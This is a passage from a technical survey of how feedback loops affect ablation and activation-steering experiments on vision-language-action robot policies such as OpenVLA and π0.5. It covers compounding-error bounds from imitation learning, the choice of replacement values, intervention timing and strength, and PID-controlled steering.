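Even beyond the threshold, a deviation takes time to grow. With a factor of 1.1, a 1 mm deviation needs 25 steps to pass 1 cm and 49 steps to pass 10 cm, so a 20-step test would show only a small deviation. The delay can be longer if nothing disturbs the system at first. Åström warns of this with the example of a loop that moves smoothly to every new target, but under a constant push develops a deviation that grows exponentially and reaches about 74 times the size of the push after five time units. An ablated policy with the same defect would pass every undisturbed rollout but fail once something knocked the arm.

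In rhythmic movement, an effect can be permanent but harmless. Kiemel, Logan and Jeka (2016), in *Using Perturbations to Probe the Neural Control of Rhythmic Movements*, treat walking as a stable cycle. After a brief disturbance the gait returns to normal, but it may stay ahead of or behind the undisturbed gait, by an amount that depends on when in the cycle the disturbance occurred. A researcher who compares a disturbed walking robot with an undisturbed copy moment by moment will then keep finding differences in leg position, even though the robot has fully recovered.

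### Mistakes that nothing can undo

The policy could still correct the deviations discussed so far, but it cannot recover if the bowl shatters. Suppose an ablation causes a fatal slip with a probability of 2% per step. The policy then completes 50 steps without a fatal slip in 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, of rollouts. If the intact policy slips with a probability of 0.2% per step, it does so in 90%. A difference of 1.8 percentage points per step therefore becomes a difference of 54 points per rollout, even though no deviation has grown.

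The timing of failures helps distinguish the two mechanisms. Slips with a constant probability cause failures from the first step onwards. Deviations that grow gradually cause none for dozens of steps and then many at about the same time, unless the starting deviations differ greatly.

### Compounding errors in imitation learning

In imitation learning, researchers train a policy to copy an expert's actions, and small errors can lead it into situations the expert never met. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Their upper bound on this loss holds for any two policies, so we can treat the intact policy as the expert and the ablated policy as the copy.

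Let T now be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states in the expert's own rollouts. If J is the expected total cost, then

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Until its first deviation, the copy sees only states that the expert also sees, so the chance that it deviates at all is at most Tε. A deviation adds at most T to the loss, so the expected loss is at most T²ε. This bound holds in any environment, including one where a single slip ruins every later step. In that environment, if slips are equally likely at each step and ε is 0.001, the expected loss is 1.3 for 50 steps and 4.9 for 100. Each is about half the bound, and doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

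When a task can only succeed or fail, a deviation can lower the score by at most 1, so the same argument limits the fall in the success rate to Tε. For example, if an ablation changes the chosen action in one out of every 2,000 states in recordings of intact 200-step rollouts, the success rate can fall by at most 10 percentage points. Researchers can calculate this limit without running any ablated rollouts. If the policy is recurrent, the ablation has to stay on throughout each recording so that the measured rate of changed actions includes its effects on memory.

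Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, improve on the quadratic bound with a training method called DAgger. They first train a policy on the expert's rollouts. They then let the policy act, record the states it gets into, ask the expert what to do in each of them, add the answers to the training data and train again. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about

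uTε

plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best available policy on all the states collected during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small number and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

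The guarantee requires an expert who can label new states on request and a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT. The training loss must be strongly convex and never smaller than the rate of wrong actions. Ross and colleagues prove the guarantee by switching from the copy to the expert one step later each time, as in the performance difference lemma. For an ablation, u is the largest one-step loss. No retraining is necessary, because the inequality behind the guarantee applies to any policy whose errors are counted on its own rollouts. If the intact policy would have acted differently at 1% of the steps in ablated 200-step rollouts, and one wrong action adds at most 3 to the loss, the total loss is at most 6. The quadratic bound with an ε of 1% would be 400, which is more than the maximum possible loss for the rollout.

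Both bounds count how often the copy's action differs from the expert's, so neither is useful when actions are continuous. A command of 2.001 cm counts as different from one of 2.000 cm, so ε is close to 1 even for an excellent copy. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore measures errors as distances. It proves that in some tasks the error during execution is at least 1.05^H times the training error, up to a constant factor and a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The multiplier is about 11 for 50 steps and about 17,000 for 200. In these tasks, deviations die out both when the system receives no commands and when the expert controls it.

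A one-dimensional version shows where the growth comes from. Suppose each step multiplies a deviation by either 1.05 or −1.05, and the learner does not know which. A correction proportional to the deviation shifts both factors by the same amount, so at least one still has magnitude 1.05 or more. In the full proof, Simchowitz and colleagues use pairs of systems that are stable without commands. The expert's rollouts look identical in both systems in a pair, but no smooth policy that copies the expert on those rollouts can stabilise both.

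The result holds for learners that do not know the dynamics and cannot consult the expert or the environment again. It also requires the policy to be smooth, have no memory and use the same amount of randomness in every state. If the system is unstable without control and the state has enough dimensions, the multiplier can reach 2^H for any algorithm or type of policy. These are worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary imitation avoids exponential growth when the expert's data cover the surrounding states densely enough.

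An ablated policy has not learned from demonstrations, so the lower bounds do not apply to it directly, but they do show that two policies can be nearly identical on intact rollouts and still produce trajectories that end up far apart. Whether this happens depends on whether the *altered* loop is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues use a definition of stability that also covers nonlinear systems. It requires the gap between two runs with the same inputs to shrink at least as fast as Cρᵗ, where ρ is below 1 and C allows for some initial growth, and gaps caused by different inputs to fade at the same rate. If the altered loop is stable in this sense, the effect of a brief change in action fades, and a sustained change of size δ produces a gap of at most Cδ/(1 − ρ).

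If the ablated policy forms such a loop with its environment, the extra cost of a whole rollout is at most

C/(1 − ρ) × (2 + Λ) × total difference in action on intact rollouts

where Λ limits how fast the ablated policy's command can change with the state. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and Λ = 1, the multiplier is 30, however long the rollout. The inequality assumes that the cost changes gradually with the state and the action. It does not cover a bowl at the edge of a table, where one more millimetre decides between success and failure.

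In a simulation of one of the hard tasks, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a policy trained in the standard way to copy an expert got worse at the task during training, even as its error on the expert's data fell. Random commands did better than all the trained policies, because the system settles on its own and random commands don't push it consistently in one direction. By the same logic, an ablation that removes a policy's corrections in a stable system may do less harm than one that distorts them.

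Some policies output several actions at once. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that executing a long enough sequence of actions without observing the state in between prevents errors from growing exponentially, if the system is stable by itself. Robot arms that accept target positions usually meet this condition, since a fast low-level controller drives the arm to each target. An error is less likely to grow out of control within a sequence, but the policy cannot correct it until the next sequence starts, so a policy that outputs eight actions at a time can correct it at the ninth action at the earliest.

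Zhang and colleagues show that adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations helps when the system is not stable by itself. The recordings then include recoveries from small deviations in the directions where errors would otherwise grow. A policy trained on these recordings should mask the effects of an ablation better, provided the ablation leaves the learned recoveries intact.

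### Correlations inside a loop

Feedback also misleads researchers who only observe a policy and do not intervene. Kennaway simulated a controller that keeps a variable P at zero. Its output O changes at a rate of −100 times P, and P is the sum of O and a disturbance D:

dO/dt = −100 × P, and P = O + D

The disturbance varied smoothly over about a second, while the controller needed about 0.01 seconds to respond. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlations were:

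| Variables | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes | 0.002 |
| Controlled variable and disturbance | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | No | −0.999 |

Kennaway regards values below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. The directly linked variables are therefore uncorrelated, while the output O and the disturbance D are almost perfectly correlated, even though D affects O only through P. The controller causes this pattern by making O cancel D, which leaves little trace of either in P. Many methods for inferring causes from observational data assume *faithfulness*, meaning that causally connected variables are correlated unless the structure of the causal graph rules it out. Control loops violate this assumption, and neither more data nor slightly different parameters will change that.

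The same could happen with a network's activations. Suppose an arm holds its gripper level while people put different weights into it, and the policy accumulates the height error in its memory. A linear probe could read the weight almost perfectly from the activations that drive the command, although the policy has no sensor for weight. This would not show that the policy perceives the weight and calculates a suitable force. Conversely, the activation that encodes the height error might correlate with neither the weight nor the command. A researcher who ranked activations by their correlation with behaviour would then put it near the bottom, even though the command depends on it at every step.

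Measuring most of a disturbance may help little in estimating P. Kennaway split the disturbance into a measured part with 90% of the variance and an unmeasured part with the rest. The sum of the output and the whole disturbance equals P exactly. When the sum included only the measured part, its correlation with P was 0.13, because the unmeasured part varied far more than P did.

Someone might reply that the link would reappear at a finer time resolution, before the controller has had time to respond. But the simulation already recorded a value every 0.001 seconds, ten times for each response time. There is also a mathematical reason why faster sampling leaves the correlation at zero. P is proportional to the rate of change of O, and the correlation between a quantity and its own rate of change depends on

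∫ O × (dO/dt) dt = ½ × (O²_end − O²_start)

with O measured from its average. This is zero if O starts and ends at the same value, and negligible in a long run if O stays within limits. The interval between samples does not appear in it. Kennaway also tried disturbances ten times faster than the controller's response, and O and P remained uncorrelated.

The reply is partly right, because with fine enough sampling a researcher can compare P with the change in O from one sample to the next, which is about −100 times P times the sampling interval. Kennaway makes a similar point about a capacitor, where the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. The relationship is visible in short stretches of the recording and disappears if the samples are too far apart. Even with fine sampling, an ordinary correlation will not find it. The researcher has to suspect the right relationship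 and measure P accurately, which is difficult because P varies only about 1/23 as much as the disturbance. In a neural policy, researchers can already record every activation at every step, so they cannot sample more finely.

Intervening on the controlled variable can fail as a remedy in two ways. Kennaway's argument implies that a push on the gripper is just another disturbance for the policy to correct. A push strong enough to prevent the correction puts the policy into a state it would not normally reach. Overwriting an activation inside the network avoids the first problem, because the arm cannot counteract the change within the same step, but the second remains if the new value is one the network never produces.

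### Where the linear theory stops

S, T and the growth factor all assume that doubling a deviation doubles the response and that two disturbances together have the sum of their separate effects. Most systems behave this way only for small deviations from a steady state or a regular cycle. In robot control, these assumptions can fail for several reasons. The mechanics and the loop gain change abruptly when the gripper touches the bowl, and motors can't respond beyond their limits. OpenVLA sorts its commands into 256 bins, so a small change in activations may have no effect on a command until the change is large enough to move it to the next bin.

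The policy may also adjust its own responses. Cowan and colleagues describe experiments with the glass knifefish, which hides in a tube and swims back and forth to stay inside when the tube moves. The fish adapts its control to the kind of movement it encounters, so its responses to simple back-and-forth motion differed from its responses to a mixture of such motions. In a linear system, they would have matched. A policy with memory could adapt in the same way, and a loop gain measured with one type of push would then be wrong for another. A researcher can check for this by applying a small push, the same push in the opposite direction, one twice as large and a combination of two. If the responses do not reverse, double and add up, the formulas for S and T do not apply under those conditions.

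The stability condition with C and ρ does not require proportional responses, so it also allows predictions for some nonlinear policies. To check the condition, a researcher can start two runs of the ablated policy from slightly different scenes and see whether they converge. If they drift apart, the same sensitivity will also add noise to later measurements. A few converging pairs support the condition only for the states they passed through.

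For a language-model agent on a website, there is usually no meaningful distance between two pages and no loop gain to estimate. The calculations for fatal slips and the bounds of Ross and colleagues still work, since they require only how often the altered agent acts differently and how much a wrong action can worsen the outcome. For most mistakes, u is small if the agent can press the back button, but it can be large once the agent has sent a payment, because even the intact agent may not be able to recover.

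## Choosing the intervention, its duration and its strength

Besides picking a component, an experimenter has to decide what to replace it with, where in the network to intervene, when to start, how long to continue and how strong to make the change. These decisions can matter as much as the component itself. For each of 12 simulated tasks, Jin and colleagues picked one feature in the robot policy π0.5 and deleted it during the last 10 steps. The arm still succeeded in 83.9% of rollouts. When they deleted the same features throughout each rollout, it succeeded in 16.7%.

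### Replacement values

Replacing activations with zeros is easiest, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, notes that zeros are usually unlike the activations that occur in training, unless the training randomly skipped layers. Averages and activations from other inputs are more natural, but they remove less information than zeros do. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that these replacements remove only the information that varies across the reference examples. If every reference rollout contains a bowl, the average activation still carries the information that a bowl is present.

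The choice between zeroing a component and resampling it from another input can decide the result. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a marker that begins every input to π0.5, whatever the task. Later parts of the network read the marker through a "value vector" at each layer. Setting these vectors to zero clearly changed the commands and raised success in simulated kitchen tasks from 107 to 140 out of 250 rollouts, a gain of 13 percentage points, although a second run gained only 6. Resampling the vectors from a different scene barely changed the commands, and success stayed at 107. The vectors evidently add a nearly constant bias, which zeroing removes and resampling preserves. A researcher who only resampled would therefore think the marker irrelevant, while one who only zeroed might think it carried information about the scene.

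No replacement always does the least damage. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeros did significantly less damage than averages. A simple safeguard is to repeat the main comparison with another replacement, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does with mean ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried four kinds of replacement on a language model, and its ranking of components remained stable.

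In a rollout, the researcher also has to choose which moments the reference activations come from. If a component encodes whether the gripper is open or closed, its average over whole rollouts lies between the two, at a value the network may never produce. It is often better to take the replacement from the same phase of another intact rollout, such as the moment when the gripper closes. This preserves information about the phase and removes what differs between scenes, such as the position of the bowl. To test whether the component tracks the phase, the researcher has to take the replacement from a different phase.

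Step numbers are a poor way to match phases, because some rollouts reach the bowl sooner than others. Also, a mean for step 190 of 200 comes only from rollouts that are still running, most of them slow or failing. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), which computes a separate mean for each position in a text, notes a similar problem. At a position that only the longest prompt reaches, the mean is that prompt's own activation.

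With resampling, the researcher can draw a new activation at every step, keep one for the whole window, or copy a continuous stretch from one donor rollout. New draws at every step make the arm jitter, while a single draw pushes it steadily in one direction, and feedback may cancel that push. A continuous stretch preserves the natural order of the activations. With any of these methods, the researcher should use the same draws for every condition in a comparison, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does, because otherwise part of the difference between conditions may come from the draws.

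### Repeating a replacement that is harmless once

Suppose a hand starts 20 cm above a bowl and one component encodes the distance between them. At each step, the policy lowers the hand by a tenth of the encoded distance. The encoded distance averages 10 cm over intact rollouts, so mean ablation makes the hand descend 1 cm per step, wherever it is.

If the researcher ablates only the first step, the hand is at 19 cm instead of 18 cm, and the following steps correct the difference. Ablating only the step at 10 cm changes nothing, because the replacement equals the true value. But if the ablation continues, the hand reaches the bowl after 20 steps and keeps pushing. The camera then shows a scene that no intact rollout contained, and the components that the researcher did not ablate respond to it. The average is also no longer typical, because it describes states that the policy has left. An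 encoded distance of 10 cm is normal, and an image of the hand touching the bowl is perhaps normal too, but the network has never received the two together.

*Let It Be Simple* (2026) reports a similar failure when an input is removed. Its policy normally receives camera images, an instruction and readings of the arm's position. Without the readings, it matched recorded demonstrations about as accurately as the full policy did (0.93 to 1.03 times the error). But when it controlled the arm, it succeeded in only 18.2% of rollouts on one suite of LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated object-handling tasks, and in 2.0% on the suite with the longest tasks.

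The experimenters then restarted failed rollouts from just before the grasp or from the grasp itself. The full policy completed 94.4% and 91.7% of these, while the policy without the readings completed 5.6%. Most of the scenes were therefore still recoverable at those points, and the altered policy failed because it could not handle them.

### Finding features from the robot's motion

An SAE can supply thousands of features for a researcher to ablate, and testing each in full rollouts would take too long. Jin and colleagues select candidates from the robot's movements, in a procedure with five stages:

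1. They record 50 rollouts per task on the four LIBERO suites and train a separate SAE for each suite and layer. On average, 64 features are active at a time.
2. They reduce the gripper's path to a few keyframes, the smallest set of points for which straight lines between them stay close to the path. A rollout has about four to seven.
3. Within each task, they group keyframes that have similar camera images, gripper states and positions in the rollout. A group counts as an event, such as a grasp or a release, if it occurs in at least half of the rollouts.
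4. They score each feature by how well its activation in the five steps on either side of an event matches a brief pulse, a step up or a step down. They subtract the average first, so a feature that is always strongly active gains nothing from that.
5. They edit the highest-scoring features one at a time while the policy controls the robot.

The keyframes depend only on the gripper's path, so the choice of events does not depend on the features under test. However, the procedure misses events that leave the path unchanged, such as an object slipping in the gripper.

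In symbols, scaling feature i by a factor α changes the layer's activations from h to

h′ = h + (α − 1) × zᵢ × dᵢ

where zᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ its direction. The size of the push depends on zᵢ, so deleting an inactive feature has no effect.

### Site

In Jin and colleagues' reconstruction test, OpenVLA almost always failed with SAE reconstructions at layers 16 and 24, although they explained at least 99.8% of the variance. At layer 31, the closest to the output, the reconstruction explained slightly less variance (99.5%), yet 34.8% of rollouts succeeded. Errors that enter at an earlier layer pass through more of the network before they reach the command. Explained variance is a poor guide to whether a site is usable, so researchers have to measure the success rate with the unedited reconstruction in place.

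The experimenters chose layer 31 for the single-feature tests in OpenVLA. In π0.5 they tested four layers each of the backbone, which processes the images and the instruction, and the action expert, which turns the result into motor commands. The table gives success rates with one feature deleted throughout the rollout, averaged over the top five features in OpenVLA and the top three in π0.5. The ranges for π0.5 show how the averages vary across the four layers.

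| Site | No edit | Ranked by match to events | Ranked by mean activation near events | Ranked by mean activation over the task | Random active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.7–96.7% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert | 96.4% | 0–15.2% | 0–0.2% | 0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, ranking features by events finds important features that the other rankings miss. In the action expert, every ranking finds features whose removal brings success rates near zero, so those rates can't show which ranking is better. Removing single features from the backbone has little effect, but the backbone is still important. Deleting 16 random active features together at its first layer cut success on one suite from 97.8% to 8.0%, while doing the same at layer 16 left it at 96.0%.

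The architecture explains much of this contrast. The action expert reads from the backbone layer by layer, so an edit deep in the backbone can affect only the few layers that follow. Nothing reads the output of the last backbone layer, so an edit there could not change the robot's behaviour. It makes sense to trace the path from a site to the motor command before interpreting a null result.

An edit's effect also depends on which of the planned actions it targets. π0.5 plans 50 actions at a time, and in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues the robot carried out the first five before planning again. Replacing the value vectors of two action tokens among those five reduced the success rate by 28.4 percentage points. The same replacement on the first and last of the 50 reduced it by 3.6 points, but the robot never executes the last action, so this edit had less opportunity to affect the outcome.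 With two other donor scenes, editing the first and last tokens changed the executed actions more than the other edit did, yet lowered the success rate by only 7.2 and 3.2 points.

Removing a large part of the network can be possible without lowering the success rate. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) blocked the π0.5 action expert's access to the backbone except at layers 14 to 16. On a real robot, the restricted model completed 67 of 100 trials and the original 64. The median successful trial became 24% shorter, although computation was hardly faster, so the restriction changed how the robot moved.

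### Start and duration

An intervention can start at a fixed step or at an event, such as the gripper coming within 3 cm of the bowl. Starting at an event ensures that the intervention affects the same phase in every rollout. It introduces no bias if the altered and intact runs share random numbers, because the runs are then identical until the intervention begins. Ending after a fixed number of steps is safer than ending at an event, because the ablation can affect when the event occurs and therefore how long the intervention lasts. For example, an ablation that is meant to end with the grasp never ends if it prevents the grasp.

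Jin and colleagues set their windows in advance, using a successful intact rollout from the same start. They deleted one event-ranked feature per task at layer 17 of the action expert, in 12 tasks with 15 starts each:

| Deletion | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Selected feature, last 10 steps before completion | 83.9% |
| Selected feature, last 30 steps before completion | 71.1% |
| Selected feature, an earlier window of 30 steps | 58.3% |
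| Selected feature, full rollout | 16.7% |
| Random feature, last 30 steps before completion | 91.7% |

The random feature is the best baseline here. The experimenters used only starts from which the intact policy had succeeded, so the intact policy's success rate was 100% by selection. It might fail from some of those starts if run again, because two runs of π0.5 from the same start can end differently. Intervening on the selected features in the last 30 steps lowered the success rate by about 21 percentage points more than intervening on the random feature did.

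Full-rollout deletion reduced success to 0% in ten tasks and left it at 100% in two, so the 16.7% average does not describe any of them. Deletion limited to one window showed differences among those ten that full-rollout deletion hid. In one task, success was 80% after deletion in the earlier window and 33% after deletion in the last 30 steps. In another, the rates were 27% and 93%, respectively.

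Jin and colleagues placed the earlier window where the selected feature was most active, and deleting a more active feature changes the activations more. Timing and the size of the change therefore varied together, so the table does not show that earlier deletion is generally more harmful. Earlier errors also have more time to grow, though the policy has more time to correct them. To separate the effect of timing from that of size, one would have to move a window of constant length while keeping the change to the activations the same size, and repeat this with a random feature at every position.

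### Strength

Deletion can be partial as well as complete. When Jin and colleagues varied α between 0 and 1 in the action expert, success on the suite of long tasks rose steadily from collapse to normal, but most of the rise took place within a narrow range of α. In that range, a small change in α changes the success rate sharply, much as a small change affects the tipping tray near its stability threshold.

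A continuous measure of behaviour gives more detail. In a task that requires placing a bowl on a stove, the experimenters scaled one feature at layer 5 of the action expert and measured how high the arm lifted the bowl:

| α | Change in maximum lift | Successful rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.1 cm | 0 of 30 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| 1.5 | +0.9 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 2 | +0.6 cm | 30 of 30 |

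Halving the feature had no clear effect, but deleting it stopped the arm from lifting the bowl. Multiplying it by 1.5 made the arm lift the bowl slightly higher, and doubling it had no greater effect. At a factor of 1.5, the lift was 2.2 cm higher than when a random feature was amplified by the same factor. Amplifying a feature chosen for lifting a milk carton worked only about as well as amplifying a random one.

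When the robot received an unrelated instruction, amplifying the bowl feature did not increase the lift. The feature therefore seems to adjust a movement that the rest of the policy has already begun, rather than produce lifting by itself.

On a real robot, the steep curve is also a safety problem, because an edit that is slightly too strong can cause large, unstable movements. Jin and colleagues therefore limited the range of α in their hardware trials. An experimenter with a simulator can locate the steep part in simulation before running hardware trials.

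### Comparisons with other directions and other tasks

The random features in Jin and colleagues' main test are not a fully fair comparison. Ranking features by mean activation selects strongly active ones, and deleting them changes the activations more than deleting random ones. Some of the difference in effect between selected and random features could therefore come from the size of this change alone.

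To test this, the experimenters weakened a selected SAE feature to α = 0.6 and computed the size of the resulting change at each step. They then made changes of the same size in directions obtained without an SAE. The comparison covered 20 tasks with ten starts each:

| Direction of the change | OpenVLA, layer 31 | π0.5 action expert, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 72.0% | 99.0% |
| Selected SAE feature | 72.5% | 77.0% |
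| Principal component | 73.0% | 79.5% |
| Single coordinate of the activations | 71.0% | 83.0% |
| Independent component | 73.0% | 84.0% |
| Random direction | 70.5% | 89.0% |
| Mean during events minus mean at other times | 72.5% | 90.5% |

In the action expert, intervening on the SAE feature lowered performance by 22 percentage points, and intervening on a random direction lowered it by 10. Nearly half of the loss therefore doesn't depend on choosing a meaningful direction. A principal component, one of the directions along which activations vary most, did almost as much damage as the SAE feature, and the confidence intervals overlap. The results suggest that the SAE found a sensitive direction, but they give little reason to think that finding one requires an SAE.

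In OpenVLA, none of the changes had a detectable effect at this strength. The comparison therefore can't show whether the 19-point loss after complete deletion was specific to the selected features. Testing that would require changes along random directions, matched in size to a complete deletion.

Matching the size of the edit at each step does not guarantee the same total over a closed-loop rollout. The experimenters used the same rule to recalculate the SAE edit from the current activations, which differ between runs once the robots' trajectories diverge. Reporting the summed size of the edits for each condition would show whether the totals differ.

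Jin and colleagues also tested specificity. They selected a feature from an event in one task and suppressed it both in that task and in a different one, for 30 events per policy. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. In π0.5, with α = 0.7, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points. The edits therefore affect behaviour, but a feature selected because it responds at a particular grasp is not necessarily specific to that grasp. Jin and colleagues suggest that many of these features contribute to reaching, grasping or transport in general.

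### Memory after the window closes

Once a window ends, the experimenter restores the component, but a recurrent policy still holds whatever it stored during the ablation. There are several ways to deal with this memory, and each measures something different:

| Treatment of the memory | What remains of the ablation |
|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged | Its effects through both the scene and the memory |
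| Copy it from the intact run at the same step | Its effect through the scene, with a memory of different events |
| Recompute it by running the intact network over the altered run's observations | Its effect through the scene, with a memory that fits those observations |
| Reset it to its initial value | Its effect through the scene, plus the effect of losing all memory in mid-task |

Leaving the memory unchanged is the natural choice for a windowed effect, since a real temporary fault would also leave traces in it. Recomputing the memory is better for testing whether the altered scene alone explains the failure. Resetting it is rarely useful, because the policy has probably never had an empty memory partway through a task.

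A language-model agent needs similar care. Its context still contains any text it wrote during the window, and the software usually stores activations from earlier text to save computation. Unless the experimenter recomputes these, the model will keep using activations computed during the ablation after the component is restored.

Policies that plan several actions at once have another kind of memory, the queue of actions not yet carried out. In Jin and colleagues' real-robot trials, π0.5 planned 50 steps at a time and carried out all of them before planning again. A 10-step intervention that began just after π0.5 had made a plan would have changed nothing, whereas one that included the moment of planning would have affected 50 steps. For such policies, counting an intervention's duration in plans is more accurate than counting it in steps.

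### Steering at a fixed strength

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steer robots with constant coefficients. They use the feed-forward layers of a transformer, whose output is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) × wᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the response of neuron i to the input x, and wᵢ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the activations. To interpret a neuron, the experimenters check which words in the model's vocabulary its vector favours. They then group neurons whose words suggest, for example, "fast", and set fᵢ(x) to the same number α for every neuron in the group at every step. Unlike a scaling factor, this override does not depend on how active the neuron would have been.

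The simulation experiments on OpenVLA used coefficients from 2 to 20 and groups of 10 or 20 neurons. On average, the "fast" groups moved the gripper 27.7% further than the "slow" groups. For neurons associated with "up", the choice of layers made a large difference. The mean displacement was 0.007 with neurons from early layers, 0.086 with those from late layers and 0.098 with those from all layers.

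On a real arm controlled by π0-FAST, a related VLA, steering the "low" and "slow" groups had the intended effects, while steering the "high" and "fast" groups gave results similar to no steering. Steering random neurons made little difference. The steered policy controlled the arm in the height test, but in the speed test the experimenters computed commands for all the steered versions and executed only the unsteered policy's commands. The speed result therefore shows how steering changed the commands in states the unsteered policy reached. It does not show what would have happened if the arm had moved more slowly.

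Jin and colleagues later applied the method to π0.5 on another robot, using neurons associated with red and yellow to direct the arm to chips of those colours. With a coefficient of 10 and ten rollouts per condition, the results overlapped with those for random directions, and naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

### Steering with a feedback controller

A constant coefficient stays the same when the arm is already high enough or when a high path would hit something. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore adjust it at every step. Their method, CTRL-STEER, measures the error eₜ between a target and the current height or speed. A PID controller, the standard type in engineering, then sets the coefficient for ten selected neurons:

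αₜ = 4.0 × eₜ + 0.5 × (e₀ + … + eₜ) + 1.0 × (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error and the third to the latest change in the error. The controller keeps αₜ between 0 and 20. The height target is twice the initial height, and the speed target is 30 cm/s. Both exceed anything the unsteered arm reached.

Another version uses a small learned network to set a separate coefficient for each neuron. The network receives the neurons' activations, their latest changes, the previous coefficients and the progress of the rollout. Babu and colleagues train it for each task with rewards for both steering and task success, starting from the PID controller's coefficients.

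They tested both versions on OpenVLA. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, their results are as follows, with 800 rollouts behind each success rate:

| Coefficient | Success, height steering | Mean height | Success, speed steering | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.4% | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed at 5 | 70.8% | 0.79 m | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3% | 0.79 m | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
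| Fixed at 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 m | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 0.79 m | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 0.79 m | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

A fixed coefficient of 5 does about as well as the PID controller, although Babu and colleagues emphasise the comparison with a fixed coefficient of 20, against which both controllers look excellent. Neither controller noticeably raises the mean height or speed. Babu and colleagues consider means misleading because the arm has to be low and slow while it grasps. For height, they instead add up the height above a threshold over the whole rollout. The PID controller scores 97.7 on this measure, compared with 96.2 without steering and 101.6 with a fixed coefficient of 10. An arm also scores higher if it gets stuck in the air until time runs out.

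The evidence is better on BridgeData V2, a set of pick-and-place tasks. The learned controller raised the mean speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and success from 40% to 48.9%. A fixed coefficient of 20 reached 25.2 cm/s, but only 14.9% of rollouts succeeded. The comparison included no weaker fixed coefficients, so it is unclear how much of the controller's advantage came from regulating the strength and how much from a lower average strength.

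*SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares adjusting the strength with keeping it fixed. The method follows one SAE feature and compares the pattern of its rises and falls with those in 24 earlier rollouts, some successful and some failed. It intervenes only if there is enough history to judge and the pattern looks more like those of the failed rollouts. It then picks the strength that should bring the pattern closest to those of the successful ones. On nine tasks with π0.5, this raised the success rate from 69.0% to 77.7%. With the same rule for when to intervene, fixed strengths of 1 and 2 gave 75.8% and 75.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on adjusting the strength.

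Timing seems to have mattered more. On another benchmark, the full method reached 36.1% success, against 23.6% for the unsteered policy. Success was 22.4% without the two conditions for intervening, and just under 25% when steering became available only after a fixed delay of 10 or 20 steps. Because the method intervenes in rollouts that seem to be failing, the phase of the task and the condition of the rollout change together, so these results do not identify a critical phase.

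*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) uses "feedback" in a different sense. Its controller adjusts steering from one layer of a language model to the next, within a single pass through the network, and does not depend on the environment's response. The paper shows that common fixed steering methods act like a PID controller with only the proportional term and leave a persistent error.

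### What a regulated intervention measures

Using a controller to adjust the steering coefficient makes steering more useful but harder to interpret. With a fixed coefficient, the experimenter compares the intact policy with the same policy after a specified change. With a controller, the coefficient depends on the state, which depends on earlier coefficients, so the experimenter compares the policy alone with the policy plus an additional controller. Similarly, a doctor can prescribe a fixed daily dose or adjust the dose after each blood test.

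A regulated intervention can therefore make a harmful change look harmless. In one of Babu and colleagues' tasks, the arm has to put a mug into a microwave, and strong fixed steering lifts the mug into the top of the microwave. The learned controller reduces the steering as the mug goes in, and the task succeeds. This is useful for control, but you can no longer tell from the success rate what the steered neurons do when they are strongly active during insertion.

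If performance improves, the cause could also be information or training that the controller adds, rather than what the neurons represent. The PID controller receives the measured height or speed, and the learned controller was trained on the task with a reward for success. The PID controller also accumulates error over time, which gives OpenVLA a form of memory, because the model itself responds only to the current observation.

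Experimenters can separate these explanations by recording the coefficients from a regulated rollout and replaying them in another rollout with a different start, so that the strengths no longer respond to the state. If the replay works equally well, regulation was unnecessary. Applying the controller to random neurons tests whether the selected ones matter, and using a fixed coefficient equal to the controller's average tests whether the variation over time matters.

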